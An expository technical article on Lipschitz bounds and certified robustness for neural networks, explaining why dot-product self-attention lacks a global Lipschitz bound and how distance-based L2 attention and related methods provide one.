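# Lipschitz-bounded self-attention and certifiably robust transformers

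## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees, and how a transformer is built

A Lipschitz bound is a proven limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. In machine learning, the function is usually a neural network, the input is an image or a text, and the output is a list of scores, one for each possible answer. If the limit is small and the top score is well above the next, it follows by simple arithmetic that no small change to the input can change the answer. Researchers were building image classifiers with such guarantees by the late 2010s. The transformer, the design behind today's language models and many vision models, is harder to bound because its central component, attention, has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. Researchers working on Lipschitz-bounded transformers replace or restrict attention, or keep the weights around it small, to try to get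 a guarantee strong enough to be useful.

The practical motive for Lipschitz bounds is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network get them wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described the problem in deep image classifiers and proposed Lipschitz bounds as a way to measure it. Many defences followed, most of them supported only by tests against known attacks. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) report in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many defences in papers at one 2018 conference were found inadequate soon after the papers were accepted. A proof covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those that no known attack produces.

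### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a vector. Unless the text names another, it is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. Any larger number that someone has proved to work is a Lipschitz bound. The bound can be much larger than the constant, but normally only a bound is available, because computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for plain fully connected networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. In practice, this rules out computing it for large networks.

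The function that triples a number has Lipschitz constant 3. The exponential function has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its slope grows without limit. On inputs no greater than 2, its slope never exceeds e², about 7.4, so e² is a Lipschitz bound there. A bound that holds only in a stated region, such as a ball around one input, is called local, and a bound that holds over all inputs is called global. Much of the later work on attention depends on the difference between local and global bounds.

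For a function with many inputs and outputs, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector, over all inputs. To show that a layer has no global bound, it is enough to find a sequence of inputs over which its Jacobian grows without limit.

Multiplication by a fixed matrix W is the easiest case, because the Jacobian is W everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest singular value and the largest factor by which W can scale a vector's length. A matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other has spectral norm 3. The simple nonlinear functions between matrices have small constants. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, has constant 1. The smoother GELU has a constant of about 1.13, according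 to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), which also corrects the softmax constant given in earlier literature from 1 to ½.

### From a margin to a certificate

Suppose a classifier has a Lipschitz bound L from its input to its vector of scores. A perturbation of size r then moves the score vector by at most L·r. The most efficient way to close the gap between the two highest scores is to lower the leader and raise the runner-up by equal amounts, and a movement of length m closes the gap by at most √2·m. The leader therefore keeps its place as long as √2·L·r stays below the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

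certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. If a classifier's two highest scores are 3.2 and 1.8, the margin is 1.4. With L = 2, the certified radius is 1.4 / 2.83, or about 0.495. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size could shift each of the 3,072 numbers by a little over two of the 255 brightness steps, or a single number by nearly half the scale. With L = 1,000,000, the radius is about one millionth, some four thousand times smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record in one pixel. The certificate is still true, but it covers no change that could occur in such a file, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

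The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound. Dividing every score by L turns any L-Lipschitz classifier into a 1-Lipschitz network, one whose constant is provably at most 1, without changing any certified radius. So neither a small bound nor a wide margin is informative by itself. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, plots the margin around one photograph for two classifiers. An ordinary network's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

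A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the picture. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless, so the standard measure, certified robust accuracy, counts only the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.25. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed inputs, is 80%, and its certified robust accuracy at 0.25 is 60%. The true share of correct and stable predictions at that radius may be higher, because a loose bound can fail to certify some stable predictions.

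Other methods can also provide a guarantee. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. It works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and each prediction requires many runs. Bound-propagation verifiers work layer by layer to bound every output the network could produce for a small region of inputs, which takes more computation as the network grows. Once L is known, the Lipschitz certificate needs one ordinary run of the network.

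### Bounding a network layer by layer

The usual way to find L is to bound each part of the network and combine the bounds. If f has bound A and g has bound B, then applying one after the other gives a function with bound A·B, since the first stretches a difference by at most a factor of A and the second stretches the result by at most a factor of B. Adding their outputs gives a bound of A + B, and concatenating them gives √(A² + B²).

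This is enough to bound a chain of fully connected or convolutional layers. Both kinds of layer multiply by a fixed matrix (a convolution is a matrix with a repeating pattern), and the functions between them usually have Lipschitz constant 1. The bound for the network is then the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while ten layers of norm 1 give a bound of 1.

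*Intriguing properties of neural networks* computed such layer bounds for an image classifier and suggested penalizing them in training. *Parseval Networks* (2017) acted on a similar idea by pushing the rows of each weight matrix towards unit length and right angles to one another, which brings the spectral norm close to 1. Brau and colleagues point out that this constraint was only approximate, because a full correction after every training step took too much computation. Spectral normalization is more direct and divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm to keep the norm at a chosen value. Tsuzuku and colleagues included the certificate in training by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, so that the network does well on a training image only if its margin is large enough to certify the radius c. By 2020, fully connected and convolutional networks had a working method, which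 was to bound each weight matrix and train the network to keep the product of the bounds small relative to the margins.

The product is often a poor estimate. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives two causes. The direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the layer before it can never produce, and ReLU and pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values) tend to bring vectors closer together. For a network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find by searching. That search can miss the steepest point, so the true excess may be smaller. They estimated that replacing the global constant with a local one around each image would have gained only about another 13%, so most of the slack came from the multiplication.

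Addition creates a separate difficulty in deep networks. Nearly all of them use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving x + f(x), because this makes training easier. By the addition rule, the bound of the sum is 1 plus the bound of f. If every block has bound 1, each sum has bound 2, and the bound of the whole stack doubles with each block. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) gives the simplest example, in which f returns its input unchanged, so x + f(x) is 2x and its Lipschitz constant is in fact 2. If f instead returns −x, the sum is always zero and its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the rule still gives 2 because it uses only the bound of f.

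One remedy is to average x and f(x) instead of adding them. In a network of m layers, (1 − 1/m)·x + (1/m)·f(x) has bound 1 whenever f has bound 1, however large m is. *Parseval Networks* already used weighted averages for this reason, and Newhouse and colleagues use this particular one for transformers. Averaging also keeps the overall bound smaller when f's bound exceeds 1. With blocks of bound 2, twelve plain residual connections give an overall bound of 3¹², about 531,000, and twelve averaged ones give about 2.6. The drawback is that each block's output has a weight of only 1/m when it is added to the running result.

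### The transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and usually small square patches in images. The network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and adds a code for the token's position. The vectors of N tokens, each with D entries, form the rows of an N × D matrix X. Each layer takes such a matrix and returns another of the same shape.

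Attention is the part of the layer in which tokens exchange information. Three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn every token's vector into three shorter ones of length d, called its query, its key and its value. For a pair of tokens i and j, the attention score is the inner product of the query of i with the key of j, divided by √d. The score is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function then converts the scores of token i into attention weights: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output for token i is the average of all the values under these weights. For the whole sequence at once:

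Attention(X) = softmax( X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d ) · X W_V

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the softmax acts on each row separately. This standard form of attention is called dot-product attention. A transformer runs H copies of it, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices and with d = D/H. It joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix, W_O. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had D = 512 and eight heads with d = 64. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which removes the scores of later tokens so that each token draws only on itself and earlier ones.

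The formula shows why the method for older networks does not work for attention. In a fully connected layer, the matrix that multiplies the input is fixed once training ends. In attention, the input appears three times, and two of those appearances determine the weights that multiply the third. Bounding W_Q, W_K and W_V does not control the effect of X on its own weights, which is why the global bound fails.

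After attention, a transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which applies two weight matrices with a ReLU or similar function between them to each token separately. Attention and the feed-forward block each have a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. A 12-layer transformer therefore has 24 residual connections. Even if every block had bound 1, each plain addition would double the overall bound, giving 2²⁴, or about 17 million, before accounting for any other part of the model.

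Layer normalization, which accompanies each block, subtracts the mean of each token vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a simpler variant in many recent models, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The original transformer normalized after each residual connection, and most later ones normalize before each block. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) observe in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that in either arrangement the vectors reaching attention have limited length, so a local bound on attention can apply to a working model even though a global one cannot exist. However, when a vector's entries are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies small differences.

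Words are discrete, but a typical Lipschitz bound for a language model is stated in terms of changes in their embeddings. A certified radius therefore protects against swapping one word for another only if it exceeds the distance between the two words' embeddings.

### Norms for sequences

Two ways of measuring a sequence recur in work on transformers. The Euclidean norm, which Castin and colleagues use, treats the whole sequence X as one long vector and takes the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The max-token RMS norm is the largest root-mean-square size of any token's vector. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) uses it to bound attention for queries, keys and values of size at most 1, and Newhouse and colleagues state their transformer bounds in it. They measure weight matrices with a matching spectral norm, rescaled for the matrix's width and height.

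The choice of norm changes what counts as a small perturbation. Suppose an input has 1,024 tokens, each a vector with 512 entries. Shifting every entry of one token by 0.01 produces a change of 0.01 in the max-token RMS norm and about 0.23 in the Euclidean norm. If all 1,024 tokens shift in the same way, the change is still 0.01 in the max-token RMS norm but about 7.2 in the Euclidean norm.

Lipschitz constants also depend on the norm. For example, a layer that copies the first token into every position, which attention can approximate by putting all its weight on one token, has constant 1 in the max-token RMS norm. In the Euclidean norm its constant is √N for N tokens, or 32 for 1,024 tokens, because one change at the input becomes 1,024 equal changes at the output. For layers that keep the shape of X, a bound of K in either norm guarantees only a bound of K·√N in the other, so a smaller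 bound in one paper doesn't necessarily mean a smoother network than a larger bound in a paper that uses a different norm. The constant in the certificate depends on the norm too. Luo and colleagues prove a general version in which the √2 of the Euclidean case becomes 2 when a perturbation is measured by its largest single entry.

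## The 2020 proof that dot-product attention has no global bound

Before 2020 nobody had analysed the Lipschitz properties of self-attention, so it was unclear whether transformers could be used where a guarantee was needed. Kim and colleagues settled the question for the standard layer by showing that dot-product attention with nonzero weight matrices has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs (Theorem 3.1). They prove this by finding a family of inputs along which one entry of the Jacobian grows without limit. The proof can be followed using tokens that are single numbers.

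### The proof with one number per token

Take one head and tokens x_1, …, x_N that are plain numbers. The query and key matrices are then numbers too, and only their product matters. Call it a, so that the score of tokens i and j is a·x_i·x_j. The value matrix multiplies everything by a constant, which can be set to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average

f_i = P_i1·x_1 + … + P_iN·x_N

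where P_ij, the attention weight of token j, is exp(a·x_i·x_j) divided by the sum of exp(a·x_i·x_k) over all tokens k.

We compute the derivative of f_i with respect to x_i, which lies on the diagonal of the Jacobian. It depends on how the softmax weights change with the scores. If the score of token k rises by a small amount h, its weight rises by P_ik(1 − P_ik)·h, and the weight of every other token j falls by P_ik·P_ij·h. The average f_i therefore moves towards x_k by P_ik·(x_k − f_i)·h.

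Token i affects its own output in three ways:

- As a value, it contributes to the average directly, with weight P_ii. This adds P_ii to the derivative.
- As a key, it changes only the score of token i with itself, at the rate a·x_i. By the softmax fact, this adds a·x_i·P_ii·(x_i − f_i).
- As a query, it changes every score at once, the score of token k at the rate a·x_k. Adding up the effects gives a times the sum of P_ik·(x_k − f_i)·x_k over all k.

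The last sum equals the weighted mean of the squared tokens minus the square of their weighted mean. That is the variance of the tokens when each one counts in proportion to its attention weight. Writing Var_i for it, the whole entry is

∂f_i/∂x_i = a·x_i·P_ii·(x_i − f_i) + a·Var_i + P_ii

When x_i = 0, every score of token i is zero, so its N weights are all 1/N, whatever the other tokens are. The first term disappears and the last becomes 1/N. Var_i in the middle term becomes the ordinary variance of the N tokens, which has no upper limit because the other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart. This makes the entry, and therefore the Jacobian, unbounded.

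### Three tokens

The smallest symmetrical example has the tokens 0, t and −t, with a = 1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 2t²/3, so the entry for the first token is 2t²/3 + 1/3. The output f_1 is exactly 0 when the first token is 0. To show what an entry of this size does to the output, the last column gives f_1 after that token moves to 0.01.

| t | Jacobian entry | f_1 after a move of 0.01 |
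|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |

At t = 100, the move changes the three scores from all 0 to about 0, 1 and −1. The weights change from a third each to about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Because the second and third tokens are 200 apart, this shifts the average a long way.

The square in t² comes from two effects. As the first token passes through zero, its output rises from nearly −t to nearly t, a change of almost 2t. Most of that change happens within roughly 1/t of zero, because the scores change t times as fast as the token does. Outside that zone the function is almost flat. With t = 100 and the first token at 1, for example, the second token's weight equals 1 to more than 40 decimal places, so small movements of the first token have almost no effect on its output.

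Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½ in every p-norm, so the softmax does not cause the lack of a global bound. Both factors of t arise outside it, one where the scores multiply two tokens together and one where the attention weights multiply the values. Brau and colleagues attribute the lack of a global bound to the multiplication in the scores.

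Smaller weights do not give a global bound either. Spectral normalization can hold a at any chosen value, but unless a is zero, moving the tokens further apart makes the entry just as large. With a = 0.01, the entry reaches 6,667 again at t = 1,000.

Later papers sometimes describe the theorem a little loosely. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), for example, says that the constant becomes unbounded as the norm of the inputs diverges. Large inputs are necessary, but the proof relies on their spread. If all N tokens equal 1,000, the variance is zero and every entry of the Jacobian is just 1/N. The sequence doesn't have to be long, since two tokens, 0 and t, give an entry of t²/4 + 1/2.

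### Vectors, heads, norms and biases

When tokens are vectors, the diagonal entry becomes a D × D block of the Jacobian with the same three terms. The matrix A = W_K W_Qᵀ/√d replaces the coefficient a, and the covariance matrix of the tokens under the attention weights replaces the variance and multiplies A. At x_i = 0 the weights are again uniform, so the diagonal of the covariance matrix contains the ordinary variance of each coordinate across the sequence.

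The three-token example carries over too. With tokens at 0, t·u and −t·u, where u is a unit vector, the middle term grows as t² unless the head's matrices cancel the direction u. They leave at least one direction uncancelled unless the head is degenerate, meaning either that A is zero, so the weights are always uniform, or that the value and output matrices multiply to zero, so the head contributes nothing.

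Kim and colleagues extend the result to many heads in one line, arguing that the layer's output is a linear combination of its heads' outputs. Strictly, this argument fails when two heads have identical queries and keys but exactly opposite values, because they cancel and the layer outputs zero for every input. Training has practically no chance of producing such an exact cancellation, so the exception doesn't matter for real models.

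The theorem covers every p-norm, which is computed by raising the absolute entries of a vector to the power p, adding them up and taking the p-th root. The Euclidean norm is the case p = 2, and the p = ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. Changing one input coordinate by h is a change of size h in all of these norms, and if one output coordinate changes by 6,667·h, the output changes by at least that much in all of them. An unbounded entry therefore rules out a bound in any p-norm, and the same reasoning covers the max-token RMS norm.

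Many transformers add a bias, a learned constant vector, to each query and key. This only moves the problem from the zero token to whichever token has a zero query once the bias is added. If the query of a one-number token x is x − 3, its scores all vanish at x = 3, and the tokens 3, 3 + t and 3 − t give the same entry as before, 2t²/3 + 1/3. With vectors, some token cancels the bias whenever W_Q has full rank, which nearly all matrices do. A causal mask doesn't help either, because the last token in the sequence still attends to all the others.

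### Two numerical checks

Kim and colleagues also tested this numerically. They first took a dot-product attention layer with trained weights, held the weights fixed, and iteratively adjusted the input to maximize the norm of the Jacobian. The norm kept increasing, with some oscillation that they attributed to the optimizer's momentum. A similar search on L2 attention, their bounded replacement that scores tokens by squared distance, settled at finite values. A finite search can't prove that the norm is unbounded, and they present the result only as a sanity check on the proof. It does show that, for trained weights, a simple optimizer can find inputs with increasingly large Jacobian norms without anyone constructing them by hand.

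The second test applies Lipschitz bounds to invertibility instead of robustness. Some generative models need layers whose input can be recovered from their output. A residual layer y = x + c·f(x), where c is a fixed scaling factor, is guaranteed to be invertible if c·f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. One can recover x by starting with a guess and repeatedly replacing it with y − c·f(guess). Each step multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant of c·f, so with a constant of 0.5, twenty steps reduce the error by a factor of at least a million.

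They ran this procedure on layers with 8 heads, 64 tokens of dimension 64 and random weights, for c = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In each of 128 inputs, one token was zero and the others were random, as in the proof. They recorded the largest reconstruction error over the 128 inputs for up to 25 steps. The procedure recovered the inputs for L2 attention when c was small enough, but not for dot-product attention. Because this experiment did not divide L2 attention by its proven bound, a c below 1 did not by itself guarantee recovery. The procedure also failed for dot-product attention with trained weights.

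The three-token example shows why. With t = 10 and c = 0.5, the entry of 67 means that one step multiplies a small error in the first token by about −33, so the guesses move away from the answer.

The experiment is good evidence that the missing bound can cause a real failure. But the inputs were chosen to include the worst point, so it provides little evidence of how often a transformer in normal use comes near one. It also tests only one way of inverting the layer, repeated substitution. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a layer can be invertible without satisfying the Lipschitz condition, and that they have not proved that a dot-product attention layer isn't. In the example, x + c·f(x) increases with the first token at a slope of about 34 near zero. A steep increasing function still has an inverse, so a method such as bisection could find that token where repeated substitution fails.

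### Bounded inputs and whole layers

The theorem applies only when token values can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues include the qualifier "for unbounded input domain" in the abstract of the 2021 conference version. If every coordinate of every token lies within a fixed range, such as −100 to 100, attention does have a Lipschitz constant, because the entries of its Jacobian vary continuously with the input and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a largest value. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) assumes bounded tokens and derives Lipschitz estimates for a general class of attention functions, using the Wasserstein distance, which can compare sentences of different lengths.

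However, the constant depends on the set. In the three-token example, it is at least 67 if tokens range from −10 to 10, and at least 6,667 if they range from −100 to 100. In *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, Emadi (2026) proves an upper bound for bounded inputs that also grows with the square of their size, so the growth in the example is of the right order. For one head, one-number tokens and weights of 1, the bound is 2t² + 1, exactly three times the entry in the example.

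*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* argues that the restriction is not a serious limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs to a model is finite and therefore bounded. This is a fair argument that a Lipschitz constant exists, but a certificate depends on how large the constant is. Kim and colleagues had already warned that knowing a function is Lipschitz doesn't tell us the size of its constant. A finite vocabulary bounds the embeddings, but the resulting Lipschitz bound could still be so large that it is vacuous.

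A second difficulty they raise is that the vocabulary limits only the inputs to the first of a transformer's many attention layers. The inputs to each later layer depend on the weights of the layers before it, so the set of possible inputs changes during training. Suppose there is no normalization and the first layer receives tokens of length at most B. An attention output is an average of values, so if the value and output matrices do not lengthen vectors, it also has length at most B. The residual connection adds this output to the input, giving tokens of length up to 2B. Since the worst slope grows with the square of the length, attention in the second layer could be four times as steep. One remedy they mention is to pass the inputs of every attention layer through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. But a sigmoid is nearly flat for large inputs, so the training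 signal that passes back through it can fade.

Theorem 3.1 covers only the attention layer itself. But Emadi proves that a complete transformer layer does have a global bound, in the max-token RMS norm, if it applies layer normalization before each block. The proof relies on normalization to limit the size of attention's inputs. However large a token is, its root-mean-square size after normalization is at most the largest learned scale plus the largest learned shift.

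The normalization step makes Emadi's bound very large. Layer normalization adds a small constant ε to the variance of a token's entries before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Emadi's bound for this step is the largest learned scale divided by √ε, which is about 316 for a scale of 1 and ε = 0.00001, a common setting. Even if attention and the feed-forward block each had bound 1 on their normalized inputs, the formula would give about 100,000 for one layer and 10⁶⁰ for twelve, which is too large to be a useful global bound for any classifier.

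## Distance-based and rescaled attention, 2020–2021

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound because a token can divide its attention evenly among tokens that are arbitrarily far apart. Kim and colleagues prevented this with L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the distance between them instead of by an inner product. A year later, *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021) kept the inner product but divided it by a measure of the inputs' size. Both layers have a global bound, but both limit where a head can direct its attention.

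### Scoring by distance

Write q_i for the query of token i, k_j for the key of token j, and d for their length. The L2 attention score is

score_ij = −‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d

The softmax turns these scores into weights as before. The highest possible score is 0, when the query and key coincide. A key far from the query gets a weight close to zero.

L2 attention is dot-product attention with a penalty on long keys. The squared distance expands to ‖q_i‖² − 2·q_i·k_j + ‖k_j‖², and the first term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a score of twice the usual inner product minus the squared length of the key, which can be computed with the same fast matrix multiplications. In a five-layer model, one pass through the training data took 115 seconds with L2 attention and 110 with dot-product attention.

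In the three-token example, with tokens 0, t and −t and all weights equal to 1, the penalty changes the first token's scores to 0, −t² and −t². At t = 10 the two distant tokens get practically no weight, so the first token's output follows the token itself and the Jacobian entry is 1, compared with 67 for dot-product attention. The entry peaks at about 1.65, near t = 1.3, and falls back towards 1 as t grows. A distant token adds to the variance in proportion to its squared distance, but its weight shrinks exponentially in the squared distance, so its contribution stays bounded.

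This argument works only for distances that affect the scores. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, W_Q reduces 512 numbers to 64, so it discards at least 448 directions. Tokens can lie arbitrarily far apart in those directions without any change in their scores, and the variance of the values would again be unlimited. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues multiply the values by an extra matrix:

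A_h = W_Q W_Qᵀ / √d

If P is the matrix of attention weights, the output of head h is P·X·A_h·W_V. Multiplying by A_h removes every direction that W_Q discards.

Kim and colleagues expect the extra matrix A_h to do little harm because W_V can transform the result afterwards, but W_V can't restore a direction that A_h has removed. When A_h removes directions, the head can pass on only features that it also uses to compare tokens. An ordinary head can compare tokens by position and pass on the word at that position.

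### Why queries and keys must share their weights

The bound also requires W_Q = W_K. Kim and colleagues show in Lemma F.1 that if W_K has full rank and differs from W_Q, L2 attention has no global bound either.

An example with one-number tokens shows why. Suppose each token x has query 2x and key x, and the two tokens are t and 3t. The first token's query is 2t, midway between the keys t and 3t, so both weights are ½ however large t is, while the values are 2t apart. If the second token increases by a small amount h, its score falls by about 2t·h and its weight by about t·h/2, lowering the first token's output by about t²·h. The Jacobian entry is −t² + ½, or roughly −10,000 at t = 100. The general proof uses the same construction with vectors, placing all the other keys at the same distance from token i's query as token i's own key.

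Tying the weights makes this arrangement impossible. A token's query then equals its key, so its score with itself is always 0. Another token gets a comparable weight only if it is close to the first, at least in the directions that W_Q keeps.

Tying the query and key weights limits how an L2 attention head can distribute its weight. A token's score with itself is 0, the highest possible score, so the token never gives more weight to another token than to itself, and any single other token gets at most ½. The other tokens combined can still get more weight than the token itself. A tied L2 head therefore can't place nearly all of its weight on the previous character, for example, as a dot-product head can. The scores are also symmetric, so the score from a pronoun to its noun equals the score from the noun to the pronoun.

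Tying also removes a matrix, which could by itself make a model worse. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues doubled the width of the shared matrix, restoring the original number of parameters. Performance stayed about the same, so they concluded that tying itself limits what the layer can express.

### The size of the bound

The proof bounds the average squared distance from token i to the other tokens, weighted by attention and measured so that each score is exactly minus the squared distance. Its largest possible value, c, is the solution of

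c · e^(c+1) = N − 1

for a sequence of N tokens. The worst case puts all the other tokens at the same squared distance, 1 + c. With 1,024 tokens, c is about 4.44. Token i then keeps 18% of its own attention, and the 1,023 others share the remaining 82%. A longer sequence allows a larger c, because more tokens can share the exponentially small weights, but c grows slightly more slowly than log N.

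Theorem 3.2 turns this into a bound for the whole layer in two norms. In the infinity norm, which takes the largest absolute entry, the Lipschitz constant is at most

(4c + 1/√d) · ‖W_Oᵀ‖_∞ · max ‖W_Q‖_∞ ‖W_Qᵀ‖_∞ · max ‖W_Vᵀ‖_∞

where each maximum runs over the heads, and the infinity norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute entries. In the Euclidean norm it is at most

√(N/d) · (4c + 1) · ‖W_O‖ · √( Σ ‖W_Q‖⁴ ‖W_V‖² )

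with spectral norms and a sum over the heads. (The printed theorem has ‖W_Q‖² under the root, but the steps of its proof give the fourth power.) For fixed weights, the infinity-norm bound grows like log N and the Euclidean one like √N · log N. Both survive a causal mask, as long as every token can attend to itself.

For one head with N = 1,024, d = 64 and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the Euclidean bound is 4 × 18.8, or about 75, whereas dot-product attention has no finite bound. But the bounds multiply when layers are stacked, so twelve such layers have a bound of 75¹², about 3 × 10²², without counting feed-forward blocks or residual connections. A classifier with that bound and a margin of 10 would have a certified radius of about 2 × 10⁻²². Averaged residual connections would reduce the bound for the twelve attention blocks to about 2 × 10¹⁰, which is still too large to certify a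 useful radius.

The bound may be loose, because its factor of √N comes from bounding the effect on each output token separately and then assuming that one perturbation is the worst case for all of them at once. Kim and colleagues used one-number tokens to search for the inputs where the layer's output changes fastest, and found a Euclidean constant that seemed to grow only like log N. Their results varied considerably between runs, so they left open whether the bound is loose or the search had missed those inputs. If the √N could be dropped, the bound would be about 2.3 for the layer in the example and about 28,000 for twelve such layers together.

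The evidence on the infinity-norm bound is clearer. With one head, one-number tokens and all weights fixed at 1, Kim and colleagues maximized the norm of the Jacobian from 50 random starting inputs for each of several sequence lengths N between 100 and 1,000. The largest values they found, plotted against log N, rose with nearly the same slope as the proven bound. This supports the bound's growth rate, at least for one-number tokens. A gap remained between the two lines, and the experiment doesn't show whether the search missed the true maximum or the constant in the bound is too large.

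### A bound for sequences of different lengths

Later in 2020, *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* used a simpler form of Kim and colleagues' distance-based scores, −‖x_i − x_j‖² with no learned query or key weights, and derived a different bound by measuring change with the 1-Wasserstein distance. It treats a sequence as a cloud of equally weighted points. The distance between two clouds is the smallest average distance that the points must travel to turn one cloud into the other, where each point's distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences. The clouds can have different numbers of points, so the bound also covers deleting or inserting a word, whereas a Jacobian describes only small movements of a fixed number of tokens.

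If the map from keys to values has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound for N tokens of D numbers each comes to about

2D · ( 0.86 · √D · √(ln N + 0.18) + √D + 3 )

This bound grows only like √(log N) with sequence length N, more slowly than either bound of Kim and colleagues, but it grows steeply with token width D. For D = 64 and N = 1,024 it is about 3,750, and a sequence a thousand times longer raises it to about 4,700. Kim and colleagues give the growth as √(D log N), which omits a leading factor of D that comes from the step that averages the values.

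In the revised version of *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) suggested that the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances, might avoid part of the dependence on width. Castin and colleagues later used that distance to study ordinary attention. Earlier tests had found that language models often completed "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with the same word, "dog". Vuckovic and colleagues suggested that attention may be too smooth, changing its output too little when a single word reverses the meaning of a sentence. They did not test this, but their concern is reasonable because a small Lipschitz constant also limits wanted changes.

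### Character-level language modelling

To test how these restrictions affect performance, Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, about a million words of newspaper text. The models had 8 heads and token vectors of 512 numbers, and the longest sequence was 288 characters. They compared dot-product attention, tied L2 attention, and a contractive version of tied L2 attention, which divides the output by the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant in the infinity norm, so that the constant is at most 1 in that norm.

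With the learning rate schedule and other settings tuned for each model, L2 attention with separate query and key weights performed about as well as dot-product attention, and tying the weights made it slightly worse. Those models stopped improving at around five layers. The contractive version was clearly worse at equal depth but kept improving with more layers.

In a second comparison, every model used a fixed learning rate. The table gives the lowest test loss each model reached during training, measured as the negative log-likelihood of the correct characters.

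| Layers | Dot-product | Tied L2 | Contractive L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 14 | failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

The best losses were 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.008 for tied L2 and 1.029 for the contractive version. The gap between the first two is too small to rank them, since the table has no repeated runs and reports the best test result from each. The contractive version needed many more layers to reach a similar loss. It reached 1.029 with 16 layers, while dot-product attention had a lower loss with only six, and 12 contractive layers did about as well as two dot-product layers.

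Dividing by the bound probably explains most of this. For a sequence of 288 characters, the factor 4c + 1/√d alone is about 14, and the norms of the weight matrices multiply it. Training can't compensate by enlarging W_V or W_O, because the bound grows in the same proportion and the division cancels the change. If typical inputs are far from the worst case, each attention block adds only a small correction to the running result, so the model needs many blocks.

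The clearest advantage of L2 attention was stable training. At the fixed learning rate, dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained at every depth up to 18, the most that fitted on one GPU. On inputs with one zero token and the others random, a trained L2 layer's outputs covered about the same range as its inputs, while a trained dot-product layer's outputs covered a much wider range. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (Qi, Wang and Zhang, 2023) also links the large Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention to unstable training. The failure depends on the training recipe, however, since OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had 96 layers of dot-product attention in 2020.

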